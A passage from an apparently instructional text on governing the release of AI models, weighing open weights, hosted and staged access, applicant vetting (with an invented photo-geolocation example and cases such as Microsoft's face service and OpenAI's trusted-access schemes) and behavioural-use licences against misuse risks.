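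Each restriction also reduces the model's benefits. Archives with confidential collections can run open weights on their own computers, but they may be unable to upload pictures to a website. The filters will reject some genuine requests. Vetting will exclude small museums and family historians who would have used the tool but never get round to applying.

To compare the options, the team can work out how many labelled prints it gives up for each person it protects:

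- Choosing the public website over open weights costs 10,000 prints and protects 15 people, or about 670 prints per person.
- Limiting the website to vetted users costs another 30,000 prints and protects 4.6 people, or about 6,500 prints per person.
- Cancelling the release costs the remaining 60,000 prints and protects 0.4 people, or 150,000 prints per person.

People who agree on every figure in the table could therefore make different choices, depending on how many labelled prints they would give up to stop one person from being found. Someone who would give up 1,000 should choose the public website, and someone who would give up 10,000 should choose vetted access. Someone who thinks no number of prints could justify the harm should cancel the release.

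The team chooses vetted access. If a print goes unlabelled now, somebody can label it next year, but a woman whose former partner finds her may have to move again, or may die. The archives would get the benefit, while strangers whom nobody asked would bear the risk. A wider release might be easier to defend, despite the same harm, if the model helped police find dozens of abducted children a year, although the police could probably get that benefit as vetted users.

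The comparison also assumes that the same 100 people would try to misuse the model however the team releases it. If a free public tool attracted 200 newcomers, as in the team's earlier calculation, open weights would add 80 people a year. If the website's filters stopped three-quarters of the newcomers too, and those newcomers gave up, the website would add 20, which is as much harm as the team first expected from open weights. The figure for vetted access would hardly change, because few people would apply to an archive tool on a whim.

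### Sharing a smaller model, or only its results

A developer can also avoid some of the trade-off by giving different users different access to a model or different versions of it. Anyone can use AlphaFold 3 through an API, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download it, which follows the pattern in Carter and Butchello's table. EvolutionaryScale offers the full version of ESM3, a general model of proteins, through an API and openly provides a smaller version, ESM3-open, for academic research.

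With the ESM3 approach, the developer doesn't have to check who wants to download the model. But the approach reduces risk only if the smaller version lacks the dangerous ability. A model's size is only a rough guide to what it can do, so the developer should test the smaller version separately. The photo team could reasonably publish the weights of a smaller model that could identify the town in a photo but not the street, provided that fine-tuning didn't restore the lost accuracy.

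Google DeepMind went further with AlphaMissense, which estimates whether changing one building block of a human protein is likely to cause disease. *Accurate proteome-wide missense variant effect prediction with AlphaMissense* (Cheng et al., 2023) provides the model's predictions for all of the roughly 71 million possible changes of this kind, but not its weights. A geneticist who finds a rare variant in a patient can look up the prediction in seconds but can't run the trained model on a protein from a virus.

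Publishing a model's results instead of the model works when the developer can predict which questions people will legitimately ask. The possible changes to human proteins are many but finite, so a developer can run a model on all of them and publish the predictions. The photo team could do the same with prints that archives already hold, publishing the location of each. Those results would not help a stalker with a picture taken last week. But archives would have to send their collections to the team and wait, and researchers could check only the published answers, not how well the model does on new pictures.

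### Releasing in stages

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news, spam and abuse, so when it announced the model in February 2019, it released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the two middle versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

*GPT-2: 1.5B release* (2019) reports what OpenAI's partners had found before it released the full model. People rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, which was already public. Other partners had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University had also trained and published their own copy of the full model that August, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

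GPT-2 didn't flood the internet with fake news, and some people call the warning a false alarm, but nobody can tell whether the delay helped or the danger was never there. Releasing the model in stages was useful because it showed that the second-largest version, which was already public, wrote almost as convincingly as the largest. OpenAI therefore had good reason to think that releasing the largest would add little risk. The students' copy also meant that waiting longer would have achieved less and less. OpenAI kept the weights of its later large language models private until 2025.

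#### Giving defenders a head start

Staged release can also mean gradually widening access to a single model. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better than earlier models at hacking computer systems. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software before attackers had a similar model.

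A head start of this kind is worthwhile only if the model is ahead of others. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, which put it about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. If the trend continued, other developers would probably catch up in about seven months, so Anthropic's restriction could give defenders some extra time, but not years.

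Who gets access first also matters. The investment firm Forgepoint points out that Glasswing's launch partners were mostly companies that own operating systems, cloud services and networking equipment. Power grids, telephone networks, transport systems and hospitals run older, less well-maintained software and often have fewer security staff, and hostile states have good reason to attack them. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations without naming them, so outsiders can't tell how well the programme covers these sectors. Some of these sectors would benefit indirectly. A hospital, for example, is safer when the company that makes its operating system fixes a flaw, though that company isn't looking for flaws in the hospital's own systems.

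On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. The US government forced Anthropic to suspend access briefly that month. The restricted stage had lasted about two months, and Anthropic then relied on the safeguards for much of the protection that limiting access to a short list of users had provided.

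#### A two-week stage

On 30 September 2026, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts, to keep it from hackers (*Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Hürriyet Daily News). It also gave the US government early access. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach". According to *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026), subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan would get the model once Google was satisfied that it was robust enough.

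That took 13 days. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders* (Oberoi, 2026) reported that the model was available in Google's app to people on either of two paid plans.

Thirteen days may be enough for expert testers to find a safeguard that fails in an obvious way, but a hospital needs longer to find and repair many flaws in its software, so the stage gave defenders a very short head start. The decision also rested on other evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers assessments of misuse for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, testing by outsiders, and tests of how well the safeguards resist attack.

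Google also has a longer-running arrangement for defenders, Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which gives governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services, among others, early access to advanced models. These include some of the sectors that Forgepoint worried about. But outsiders may not know how to qualify for such access. When Google restricted another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners in July, it published neither its selection criteria nor a date for general release, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

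As with a test, the developer should write down in advance what it needs to learn from each stage before moving to the next. Otherwise it tends to move on when the product is ready or a competitor releases something. For example, the photo team could decide what share of a red team's requests its filters must block before it opens the website to the public.

### The case for openness

Many scientists object to restrictions like these. *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 without the model's code. More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter of protest because, without the code, other researchers couldn't properly test the results or build on them. Google DeepMind released the code in November and let academics apply for the weights.

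Carter and Butchello found the same tension in their interviews. Most scientific journals and many funders require authors to make data and tools openly available, so researchers who restrict a tool have fewer places to publish. Carter and Butchello suggest that a platform for restricted tools could give the full code, data and weights to those who need them for peer review. The platform would be less useful to a student who wants to repeat the work ten years later, because it may have closed by then.

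#### Commercial motives

Critics of secrecy also suspect that companies use safety as an excuse to protect their products. Google DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs designs drugs with AlphaFold 3, so it had an interest in keeping the model from competitors. Carter and Butchello report that safety is often one of several reasons for restricting a tool, along with commercial interests and contracts with data suppliers.

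A company may also have commercial reasons to release weights, such as getting others to build on its model or increasing demand for its other products (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). A restriction is therefore better judged by whether it fits the danger than by the company's motives. AlphaFold 3's weights are available to academics but not to companies, which does much more to protect drug revenue than to stop an attacker, who might well work at a university. A restriction based on misuse would depend on what people intend to do with the model and whether they can keep it secure.

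#### Defenders and concentrated power

Defenders may also need open models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, argues that security teams can inspect and adapt such models and run them on their own systems, which lets them respond faster and depend less on a few companies. Early-access programmes partly meet this need, but they help only the defenders the developer chooses.

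Even the photo locator could help protect people. A women's refuge could use it to check whether a resident's picture reveals the building's location before she posts it. With open weights, the refuge could do this without sending the picture to anyone. The team could provide most of the same benefit by accepting refuges as vetted users and deleting their pictures immediately, but the refuges would have to trust the team to delete them.

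Another argument for openness is that it spreads power. If only a few companies hold the best models, they decide who benefits and on what terms. According to the framework, open weights let more countries and organisations develop, evaluate and govern AI. This is a serious argument for large general-purpose models and some narrow ones. A face matcher that only the police can use gives them an advantage over protesters and journalists, who can't examine it for errors. Publishing the weights would let outsiders find those errors, but it would also let stalkers use the face matcher, so giving independent auditors access seems better. The argument about power has little force for the photo team's model, because nobody gains much power by controlling a tool for labelling old prints.

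#### Whether hosted access reaches more people

Carter and Butchello's strongest reply is that an open model can still be hard to use. Someone who downloads a biological tool needs a suitable computer and enough technical skill to run it and interpret its output. An API with a simple interface can remove much of that work, so it can reach more people than a download. Several of their interviewees gave the example of Galaxy Hub, which provides tools for analysing biological data.

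Hosting a model has benefits, but a developer that hosts a model can also publish its weights. If it publishes only the weights, someone else may build a website where people can use the model. Hosting therefore makes up for some of what people lose when a developer withholds the weights, but those who need to run the model privately or change it still can't.

Hosting also has to continue for as long as people need the tool. Carter and Butchello's interviewees mentioned the cost of computing, software maintenance and user support. If a university team loses its funding or the one person who understands the server, everyone may lose access to the tool, whereas a downloaded copy would still work. Some scientists are reluctant to identify themselves because they fear their research interests could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation, and others might not trust a platform run by the US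 government. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly, which would solve the problem of keeping tools online but not the lack of trust.

### Tiered and staged release of open weights

Several recent proposals try to keep the benefits of open weights while withholding the riskiest models. Özcan and colleagues recommended in 2025 that a model's openness depend on evidence of its safety. Most models could stay fully open. If a model passed a danger threshold but was clearly useful to science, its developer could let credentialed researchers download it, as some medical databases do with patient data. Other researchers could experiment in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can use the model without getting its weights.

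They also describe how, without a common standard, one company can restrict a model while another freely releases one of similar general ability. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons. That July, DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure the same risks as Anthropic's tests, so the higher score doesn't mean R1 was equally dangerous.

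The 2026 framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable, even if someone maliciously modifies the model. The developer may publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with protections. The developer should release the model in stages, restrict it to certain users or uses, or host it while deciding about the weights.
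- **Red:** the risk is unacceptable. The developer should suspend the release and assess the model again.

The condition about modified versions makes the green zone much stricter. Users can often fine-tune away an open model's refusals, so the developer has to judge the model by the worst a skilled team could get it to do. The framework therefore recommends treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

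Its example of staged release is GLM-5.3, one of Z.AI's own models. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and it released the weights only after the safety evaluations and other preparations were complete. This order gives the developer a chance to stop before releasing the weights, which can't be undone. But the hosted stages mostly show how people use the model with its safeguards on. They show little about what people will do with a modified copy, so the developer has to learn that from its own tests.

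Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want regulators or a standards body to set the tiers, since developers have a stake in the result. The first tier is for learning, and its models may have open weights. The second is for research and development, with checks that become stricter as models become more capable. The third is for the most capable systems, which vetted organisations could use but nobody could download. A model's tier depends on its capability, how independently it acts, how dangerous its field is, and its intended use together with its safety record. If these factors indicate different tiers, the highest one applies.

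Leaving the decision to regulators reduces the developer's conflict of interest, but it also gives governments control over who gets the best models, so it may only move the concentration of power. The tiers also wouldn't do much about the photo team's problem. Its model is small compared with leading AI models, does nothing until someone uploads a picture, and belongs to none of the dangerous fields that Toh and Jain list, such as biological design, defence and aviation. It would probably fall into one of the two lower tiers, where they consider open weights acceptable, even though the team estimates that publishing the weights would lead to 20 more people being found each year.

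## Deciding who may have access

The photo team has chosen to host its model for vetted users only. It expects this release to help stalkers find 0.4 more people a year, compared with 20 for open weights, but the estimate holds only if the team can tell archivists from stalkers. For each applicant, it has to answer three questions:

1. Is this person who they say they are?
2. Do they belong to an organisation with a proper interest in the model?
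3. Does their project need this model?

A stalker might apply in the name of a real archivist. The team can catch him by looking up the archive's phone number, calling it and asking for the archivist. If he applies under his own name and works at a bank, the team can refuse him because he has no connection to an archive.

The hardest applicant to catch is a stalker who works at an archive. His name and employer are genuine, so the team has to ask what he wants to do with the model. If he says he is labelling 3,000 prints from the 1930s, the team can ask the head of collections whether that project exists. But he may have a genuine project and still use the model to stalk someone, so even careful checks will let some misuse through.

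### Checks that match the risk

Companies that make DNA to order already have to decide whom to supply, because a customer could order part of a dangerous virus. If an order doesn't resemble any known pathogen or toxin, good practice is to check that the customer belongs to an institution. If an order does resemble one, the companies check much more, and they often want signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer.

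Carter and Butchello adapted these practices to biological AI tools. The checks become stricter as a tool's risk level rises, and each level includes the checks from the levels below it.

| Risk level | What the developer establishes | Ways to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Nothing | None |
| 2, low | The applicant is identifiable and belongs to a suitable institution or group | Automated check of an email address or phone number; institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation; a website, if the institution is unfamiliar |
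| 3, medium | The applicant's identity is more certain, and they are part of the scientific community | Phone or video call, or government identity document; publications, conferences or the employer's mission; training on preventing misuse, if available |
| 4, high | The applicant has a specific project that needs the tool | Grant documents; evidence that the institution supports or oversees the project; contact with a colleague who knows the plans |

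These checks apply to people who want the full model, and hosted use requires less checking. Carter and Butchello offer them as guidance and accept that the decision ultimately depends on someone's good-faith judgement.

Even at level 4, the checks are lighter than those for a high-risk DNA order, because an AI tool supplies only a design, while a DNA company supplies physical material. Carter and Butchello add that a tool connected to laboratory robots may need more oversight. But a DNA company can examine each order before filling it, whereas a developer who hands over a model gives the user everything the model can do, including things the user never mentioned.

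One US national laboratory separately approves each use of its model for predicting how epidemics would spread in the United States. Staff consider the model sensitive because it contains detailed information about the country's geography and population. When a federal agency wants a prediction, the laboratory runs the model itself and briefs the agency on the results. This gives the laboratory close control over the purpose of each run, but the model's heavy computing needs limit how many requests the laboratory can handle.

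The photo team can't copy the table exactly. It would learn little about an archivist in a county records office from publications and conferences, so it would do better to check the archive's staff page or a professional association's member list. It should also ask every applicant about their project, even if the model's risk level wouldn't require that, because purpose distinguishes the stalker from an archivist.

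### What the photo team's checks achieve

As an invented example, suppose 2,000 legitimate users and 20 people with bad intentions apply in a year. Based on its checks, the team refuses 5% of the legitimate applicants and 90% of the others.

| Applicants | Apply | Refused | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 2,000 | 100 | 1,900 |
| Ill-intentioned | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Total | 2,020 | 118 | 1,902 |

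The model raises a stalker's chance of finding their target from 10% to 30%, so the two stalkers the team admits find 2 × 0.20 = 0.4 more people a year. If the team admitted every applicant, the 20 stalkers among them would find 20 × 0.20 = 4 more. The checks therefore protect 3.6 people a year and turn away about 28 legitimate applicants for each person protected.

Of the 118 people the team refuses, 100 are legitimate. As with the fraud predictor's flags, this happens because bad intentions are rare. The team should treat a refusal as a sign that it lacked proof, and shouldn't pass refused applicants' names to anyone else as suspects.

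The estimate is also based on the assumption that only 20 of the 100 people who try to find someone each year would apply. If all 100 applied, the team would admit 10, and they would find two more people a year.

#### Testing the 90%

The 90% refusal rate matters most to the people at risk, but the team can't observe it directly because a successful liar looks like any other user. The team could ask volunteers to submit false applications without telling the staff who review them. If the staff refused 18 of 20 false applications, the measured rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. At 68%, the team would admit about six of the 20 ill-intentioned applicants, who would find 1.3 more people a year.

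The volunteers should include someone who knows how stalkers behave. A computer scientist might think of inventing an archive, while a refuge worker might suggest that a stalker would get a friend at a real archive to apply for him.

#### Who the refused applicants are

A low overall refusal rate can hide a very high one for a particular group. Suppose 1,800 of the legitimate applicants work at established archives and 200 at village museums run by volunteers. If the team refuses 18 from the archives and 82 from the museums, its overall refusal rate is 5%, but it has refused 1% of the archivists and 41% of the volunteers.

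If the team relied on institutional email addresses, it could easily turn away legitimate applicants. These addresses are quick to check, but a village museum may use an ordinary Gmail account because it can't afford anything else. Carter and Butchello report that common measures of legitimacy favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Several of the experts they interviewed wanted more flexible criteria, and one wanted a person, rather than automated checks, to evaluate the evidence.

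Human review can admit legitimate applicants who were refused, but it also gives a persuasive liar another chance. Suppose a reviewer reconsiders all 118 refusals and admits 80 legitimate applicants and one stalker. The model now has 1,980 legitimate users and three ill-intentioned ones, who find 0.6 more people a year instead of 0.4. That increase amounts to one more person found every five years.

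The team can't tell from its earlier choices whether that is worthwhile. It expects its 1,900 legitimate users to label 60,000 prints a year, or about 32 each, so the extra 80 would label about 2,500 a year. That is roughly 12,600 prints for each additional person found, which falls between the 6,500 the team has already given up to protect one person and the 150,000 it declined to give up.

The reviewer can learn more by asking for new evidence instead of a better story. A volunteer at a village museum, for example, could give the name of the local librarian or send a photograph of the boxes of prints with a handwritten code the team has just chosen. Either would be easy for an honest applicant to provide but hard for a stalker with no connection to a museum.

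#### The time it takes

A half-hour video call with each of the 2,020 applicants would take 1,010 hours, or about 25 weeks of full-time work. A small university team can't spare that much time. But if the team could decide 1,700 applications from emails and staff pages alone, calls for the other 320 would take four weeks.

Many of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that simple registration, with a confirmed email address and affiliation, would reduce risk without burdening users much. Registration may still be too much work for a laboratory whose staff change often, because someone has to keep running it for years after the student who set it up has left. The checks for higher risk levels need continuing funds and support.

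### Microsoft's rules for face recognition

Since 2022, Microsoft has required customers to register and get approval before using its Face service to check whether two pictures show the same person or to search for a face in a collection. Anyone can use the service to find faces in a picture without registering, because finding a face doesn't reveal whose it is.

Many customers were already using face matching when Microsoft introduced the rule. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* gave them a year to apply for approval, and any still without it on 30 June 2023 lost access.

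Applicants must choose their purpose from a list. Microsoft lets companies use face matching to confirm a new customer's identity, open doors for staff or search media archives, among other things. Public bodies may also use it to look for missing people or to respond when someone's life is in danger. They may use it to help prosecute or defend a suspect, but only if the suspect is an adult already in custody, the use has specific legal authority, and the country has an independent judiciary.

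Other rules exclude customers regardless of their purpose. Police departments in the United States, and anyone working for them, may not use the service. Police elsewhere may not use it to identify passers-by in real time with body or patrol car cameras.

The ban on American police prevents a department in Ohio from using the service even to look for a missing child, which is an approved purpose for other public bodies. But the ban is much easier to enforce than a promise to use the service only for approved purposes, because Microsoft can usually tell that a customer is a police department, while it would struggle to find out why an officer had uploaded a particular face.

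Microsoft has disclosed at least one refusal, to a Californian police department that wanted real-time face recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. That decision came from a separate process in which Microsoft's staff review its own higher-risk projects. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 450 of these "Sensitive Use" reviews between July 2025 and June 2026. To judge how strict the process is, outsiders would also need to know how many projects Microsoft rejected or changed.

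#### Favouring good customers

Microsoft offers face matching only to what it calls managed customers, who work directly with its account teams. It decides at its sole discretion whom to admit. Similar registration rules apply to several of its other narrow tools, including speaker recognition, celebrity recognition in pictures, and custom synthetic voices.

One safety argument for admitting only managed customers is that an account manager who has dealt with a company for years is more likely to notice a false story than a clerk who reads a form. But companies generally assign account managers to customers who spend a lot, and spending doesn't make a purpose safe. A small museum without an account manager wouldn't qualify, even if it wanted to identify people in old newsreels, which is close to a purpose on Microsoft's list.

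Microsoft could keep most of the safety benefit by letting small organisations apply through a body that knows them, such as a national museums association. Microsoft already reserves the right to make customers periodically reconfirm their details. This is useful for customers of any size, because a company may change its business after Microsoft has approved it.

### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI runs separate admission schemes for models that help with biology and with computer security. The biology scheme mainly vets organisations, while the security scheme also admits individuals.

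#### Life sciences

GPT-Rosalind is a language model for research in biology and drug discovery. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), in June 2026 the company offered a new version only to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners that worked on beneficial uses and had strong security and governance. The security condition goes beyond the three basic questions. An honest institute with poorly protected accounts could unknowingly let a criminal use the model.

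The first principle for judging applicants in OpenAI's application form, *Request access*, is beneficial use, which includes legitimate scientific research. When OpenAI can't admit an organisation, it says the organisation may be eligible later. This is useful to know, but an appeal would offer much more, because a refused applicant could learn the reason and respond to it.

OpenAI has gradually admitted more kinds of users. In May it extended access to vetted developers working on biodefence and to US government partners. In September it ended the preview and opened the scheme to eligible organisations worldwide, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026).

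Money still affects who can apply. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, organisations need an Enterprise or Business agreement before they can request the model. Paying for one doesn't guarantee approval, and within an approved organisation only approved users get access. This last rule matters because vetting an organisation doesn't vet everyone connected with it. For example, Clearview AI's investors and friends could use its face search even though they weren't doing police work.

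OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* describes the sponsored access for academic laboratories that the company introduced in October. The plan reduces the advantage of rich companies over universities, but only laboratories at American universities can apply. A university laboratory in Nairobi would have to use the commercial route, even if its project were identical to one in Boston.

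#### Computer security

An independent security researcher may have no institution to vouch for her, so a scheme based on affiliation would exclude her. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, lets individuals prove their identity through an automated check. OpenAI's models then refuse fewer of their security requests.

Proof of identity makes misuse riskier for a user, since OpenAI knows whose account it was, but it doesn't show that the user has good intentions. Trusted users still have to follow OpenAI's usual rules, which prohibit stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission.

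OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) announced that trusted access would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with higher tiers for people who could give further proof that they defend computer systems. Those in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to help analyse software without its source code. OpenAI first offered this model to a limited group of security companies, organisations and researchers. It warned that it might restrict the model where it could see less of what users were doing, such as on another company's platform.

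OpenAI wrote that it would be neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants to use clear, objective criteria and to automate more of the checks over time. This could make decisions faster and more consistent, but an automated check can make the same mistake thousands of times. If the identity software can't read a certain country's documents, for example, every applicant with only those documents will fail. OpenAI could have staff examine the applications that the software rejects, which would add the human review that Carter and Butchello's interviewee wanted.

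The expansion shows that a company can run identity checks on a large scale. It doesn't show how well the checks separate defenders from attackers, because OpenAI didn't announce how many people had applied or how many it had refused. Even those numbers wouldn't show how many attackers it had admitted. To learn that, OpenAI would need something like the photo team's false applications.

OpenAI has also tried to make access cheaper. Its first security programme included $10 million in credits for teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws, which favours those already established. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and other support for people who protect essential services, under *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. A small hospital may benefit from the training as much as from the lower price, since it may have nobody who knows how to use such a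 model.

### Relying on someone else's checks

Databases of sensitive biological information restricted access long before these models existed. To use GISAID, which holds genetic sequences from influenza and other viruses, researchers register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. At UK Biobank, a large collection of health and genetic data, an access committee checks that applicants are "bona fide researchers". The committee can examine applicants more closely than GISAID's registration process can, but its review takes longer.

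A developer can sometimes reuse an existing decision about who may have access instead of making its own. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe a model that predicts from a patient's medical history whether they will develop a chronic disease such as cancer or heart failure. They trained it on the records of more than 5 million people in Taiwan and the United States. When set to wrongly flag 1% of people without a disease, the largest version identified on average about 42% of the American patients who would develop one and 74% of the Taiwanese patients.

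Doctors could use these predictions to offer earlier screening, but an insurer could use them to avoid people who are likely to become ill. Sun and colleagues plan to publish their code but give the weights only to researchers who have separately obtained access to the Taiwanese health database. A research institution in Taiwan can apply for that access if it has approval from an ethics board and follows the health ministry's rules. A foreign institution has to work with a Taiwanese one. When they applied for access, Sun and colleagues had to submit their research protocol and a list of everyone who would use the data.

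This arrangement takes very little of the developers' time, because Taiwanese institutions have already checked who the researchers are and what they are studying. It also reduces the risk to patients' privacy. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees called biological AI tools a condensed form of their training data, and people who are already allowed to study the records have less to gain by trying to extract them from the model's weights.

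But the database rules were not written for this model. About 2 million of the patients were American, and permission to study Taiwanese records is irrelevant to their privacy. An ethics board that approves a study of heart disease may never consider what an insurer could do with the finished model. The condition also excludes people who want the model but not the records. A hospital in Kenya that wanted to try the model on its own patients would first have to find a partner in Taiwan.

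#### Different checks for different files

A study Microsoft published in *Science* in 2025 tested whether AI tools could disguise dangerous genetic sequences from the screening software that DNA companies use. The results could help those companies improve their software, but some of the data and tools could also help someone get around it. Microsoft worked with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) on a scheme that gives tiered access to the materials.

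Carter and Butchello describe a very similar plan by a small, unnamed international organisation. The organisation would check each applicant's identity and connection to the life sciences, and expect a reasonable explanation of why they wanted the materials. Applicants would then sign an agreement whose terms depended on which materials they received. This is fairer than setting the same terms for all materials, since a scientist who only wants to check the study's statistics may not need the tool that produced the sequences. The organisation expected to spend staff time on every applicant and possibly to pay lawyers to write the agreements.

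#### Shared platforms

Carter and Butchello suggest that developers share the work of checking users through common platforms. A platform could check each scientist once, using the same criteria for everyone, and then give them access to many tools. Some funders and research groups already know their members and projects, which would make the checks easier. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to a platform for its own biological AI tools.

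Relying on existing networks can also keep newcomers out. One small foundation in Carter and Butchello's case studies had so far shared its data mainly with people it already knew, so it hadn't needed formal checks. That works well for those people, but a capable scientist whom nobody there knows needs another way to apply.

Scientists who are reluctant to identify themselves have more to fear from a shared platform, because it collects a list of people and what they study. The photo team could have the same problem with a historian documenting a massacre that her government denies. Her work gives her an excellent reason to use the model, but it also makes it reasonable for her to refuse to send anyone a copy of her passport.

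Platforms can reduce this danger by keeping less information. A staff member could check an identity document during a video call and record only that the name matched. A trusted body, such as an international association of historians, could confirm that it knows the applicant without telling the platform her name. The platform would then have to rely on the association to identify her if she misused the model, so this method suits tools whose misuse would do limited harm. For scientists who distrust the US government, an international organisation may be a better host than an American national laboratory, though the country where it is based could still demand its records. States may also add nationality rules, which no platform can waive.

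### Publishing the criteria and hearing appeals

Carter and Butchello recommend criteria that are transparent, defensible and consistently applied. If a developer keeps its criteria secret, a refused applicant can't tell whether she lacked a document, came from the wrong country or was considered a poor customer. One objection is that a stalker could also read published criteria and tailor his answers to them.

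That is a good reason to choose checks that still work when people know about them. The photo team can say publicly that it phones the archive, because it looks up the number itself and a stalker can't easily arrange for the right person to answer. It should keep suspicious patterns private, such as the inconsistencies that make its staff look more closely at an application.

The team could also tell refused applicants what evidence was missing and let them appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision. If the team strongly suspects an applicant, it might give only a general reason, to avoid helping them make their story more convincing.

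The evidence for all these remedies is weak. Carter and Butchello based theirs on six case studies, interviews with 15 other people and a workshop, and didn't measure how many honest applicants each remedy would help or how many dishonest ones it would admit. The photo team can start to find out by recording the size and country of each applicant's institution, the team's decision and the result of any appeal. If the team refuses 41% of village museums and reverses most of those decisions on appeal, its first check is too strict for them, and it should accept other evidence from the start.

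## Enforcing the limits with licences, hosting and withheld parts

In the photo team's invented example, 1,902 people a year pass the checks, and two of them are stalkers. Some of the others may also use the model in ways the team never intended. For example, an archivist might lend her password to a cousin who investigates insurance claims. The team therefore needs limits that still apply once people have access.

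A team can forbid certain uses of its model in a licence, keep the model on its own servers, or withhold the parts that make it most dangerous. A licence works only if users obey it or fear a lawsuit. Hosting works only while the team keeps control of the weights, and withholding a part works only until someone else replaces it.

### Licences that forbid certain uses

A licence is a contract in which a model's owner lets other people use it on certain conditions. A behavioural-use licence lets people copy and use the model but forbids listed uses. Many developers call such licences Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) argued for them because courts can enforce a contract, whereas nobody can directly enforce ethical guidelines.

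Contractor and colleagues wrote example clauses for narrow tools, based on weaknesses that each tool's documentation already listed. An object detector that did badly in poor light got a clause against use "in the context of law enforcement, security, or surveillance". A weather forecaster built on data from the northeastern United States got one against forecasts for anywhere else. They also suggested forbidding the use of an image captioner to tell visually impaired people what is in front of them, because a wrong caption could send a person into traffic, even if the use was well meant.

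The photo team's clause could forbid using the model to find where a living private person lives, works or is staying, unless that person agrees.

A licence binds only the people who accept it, so it has to be passed on with the model. The sample licence in the same paper requires anyone who redistributes any part of the software to include the full licence, and its restrictions also cover modified versions. For biological tools, Carter and Butchello suggest an ordinary open-source licence at risk level 1. At level 2, users could share the tool only with other identifiable, legitimate users, and at levels 3 and 4 they could not share it. They also suggest clauses that require users to leave built-in safeguards, such as watermarks, in place.

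#### Signing instead of clicking

People usually accept a software licence by clicking a button, often without reading it. Carter and Butchello suggest that developers of the riskier biological tools could require a signature instead. A signature is better evidence of who agreed to what, and if a university official has to sign too, the university has more reason to supervise the laboratory. But a signature can't stop anyone from copying a file, and it is weak evidence if the developer hasn't checked who is signing.

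Signed agreements also take more time and money. One small foundation in Carter and Butchello's case studies shares datasets for building biological AI tools. Its contributors wanted different terms, and working out an approach took a lot of time and legal fees. Organisations that collect tools from several developers must track each developer's terms. There is no standard licence for biological AI tools yet, and several people interviewed for the case studies said one would help.

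#### Who can sue, and for what

Only the owner of the model, or someone acting for the owner, can enforce the licence. Contractor and colleagues write that the owner could sue for breach of contract or infringement of intellectual property. The infringement claim may be weak for weights, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects numbers produced by a fitting procedure. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) report in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* that nobody had yet tested behavioural use clauses in court.

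Even a successful lawsuit might achieve little. Suppose the photo team had released its weights for free under the sample licence, and a stalker used them to find a woman. The team could end his permission to use the weights, announce the violation on its website, and demand that he destroy his copies and confirm this in writing, but he might keep a copy anyway. The team might not win much money, since it had given the model away and lost no income. Because the woman isn't a party to the licence, she usually couldn't sue under it and would have to rely on the police and other laws.

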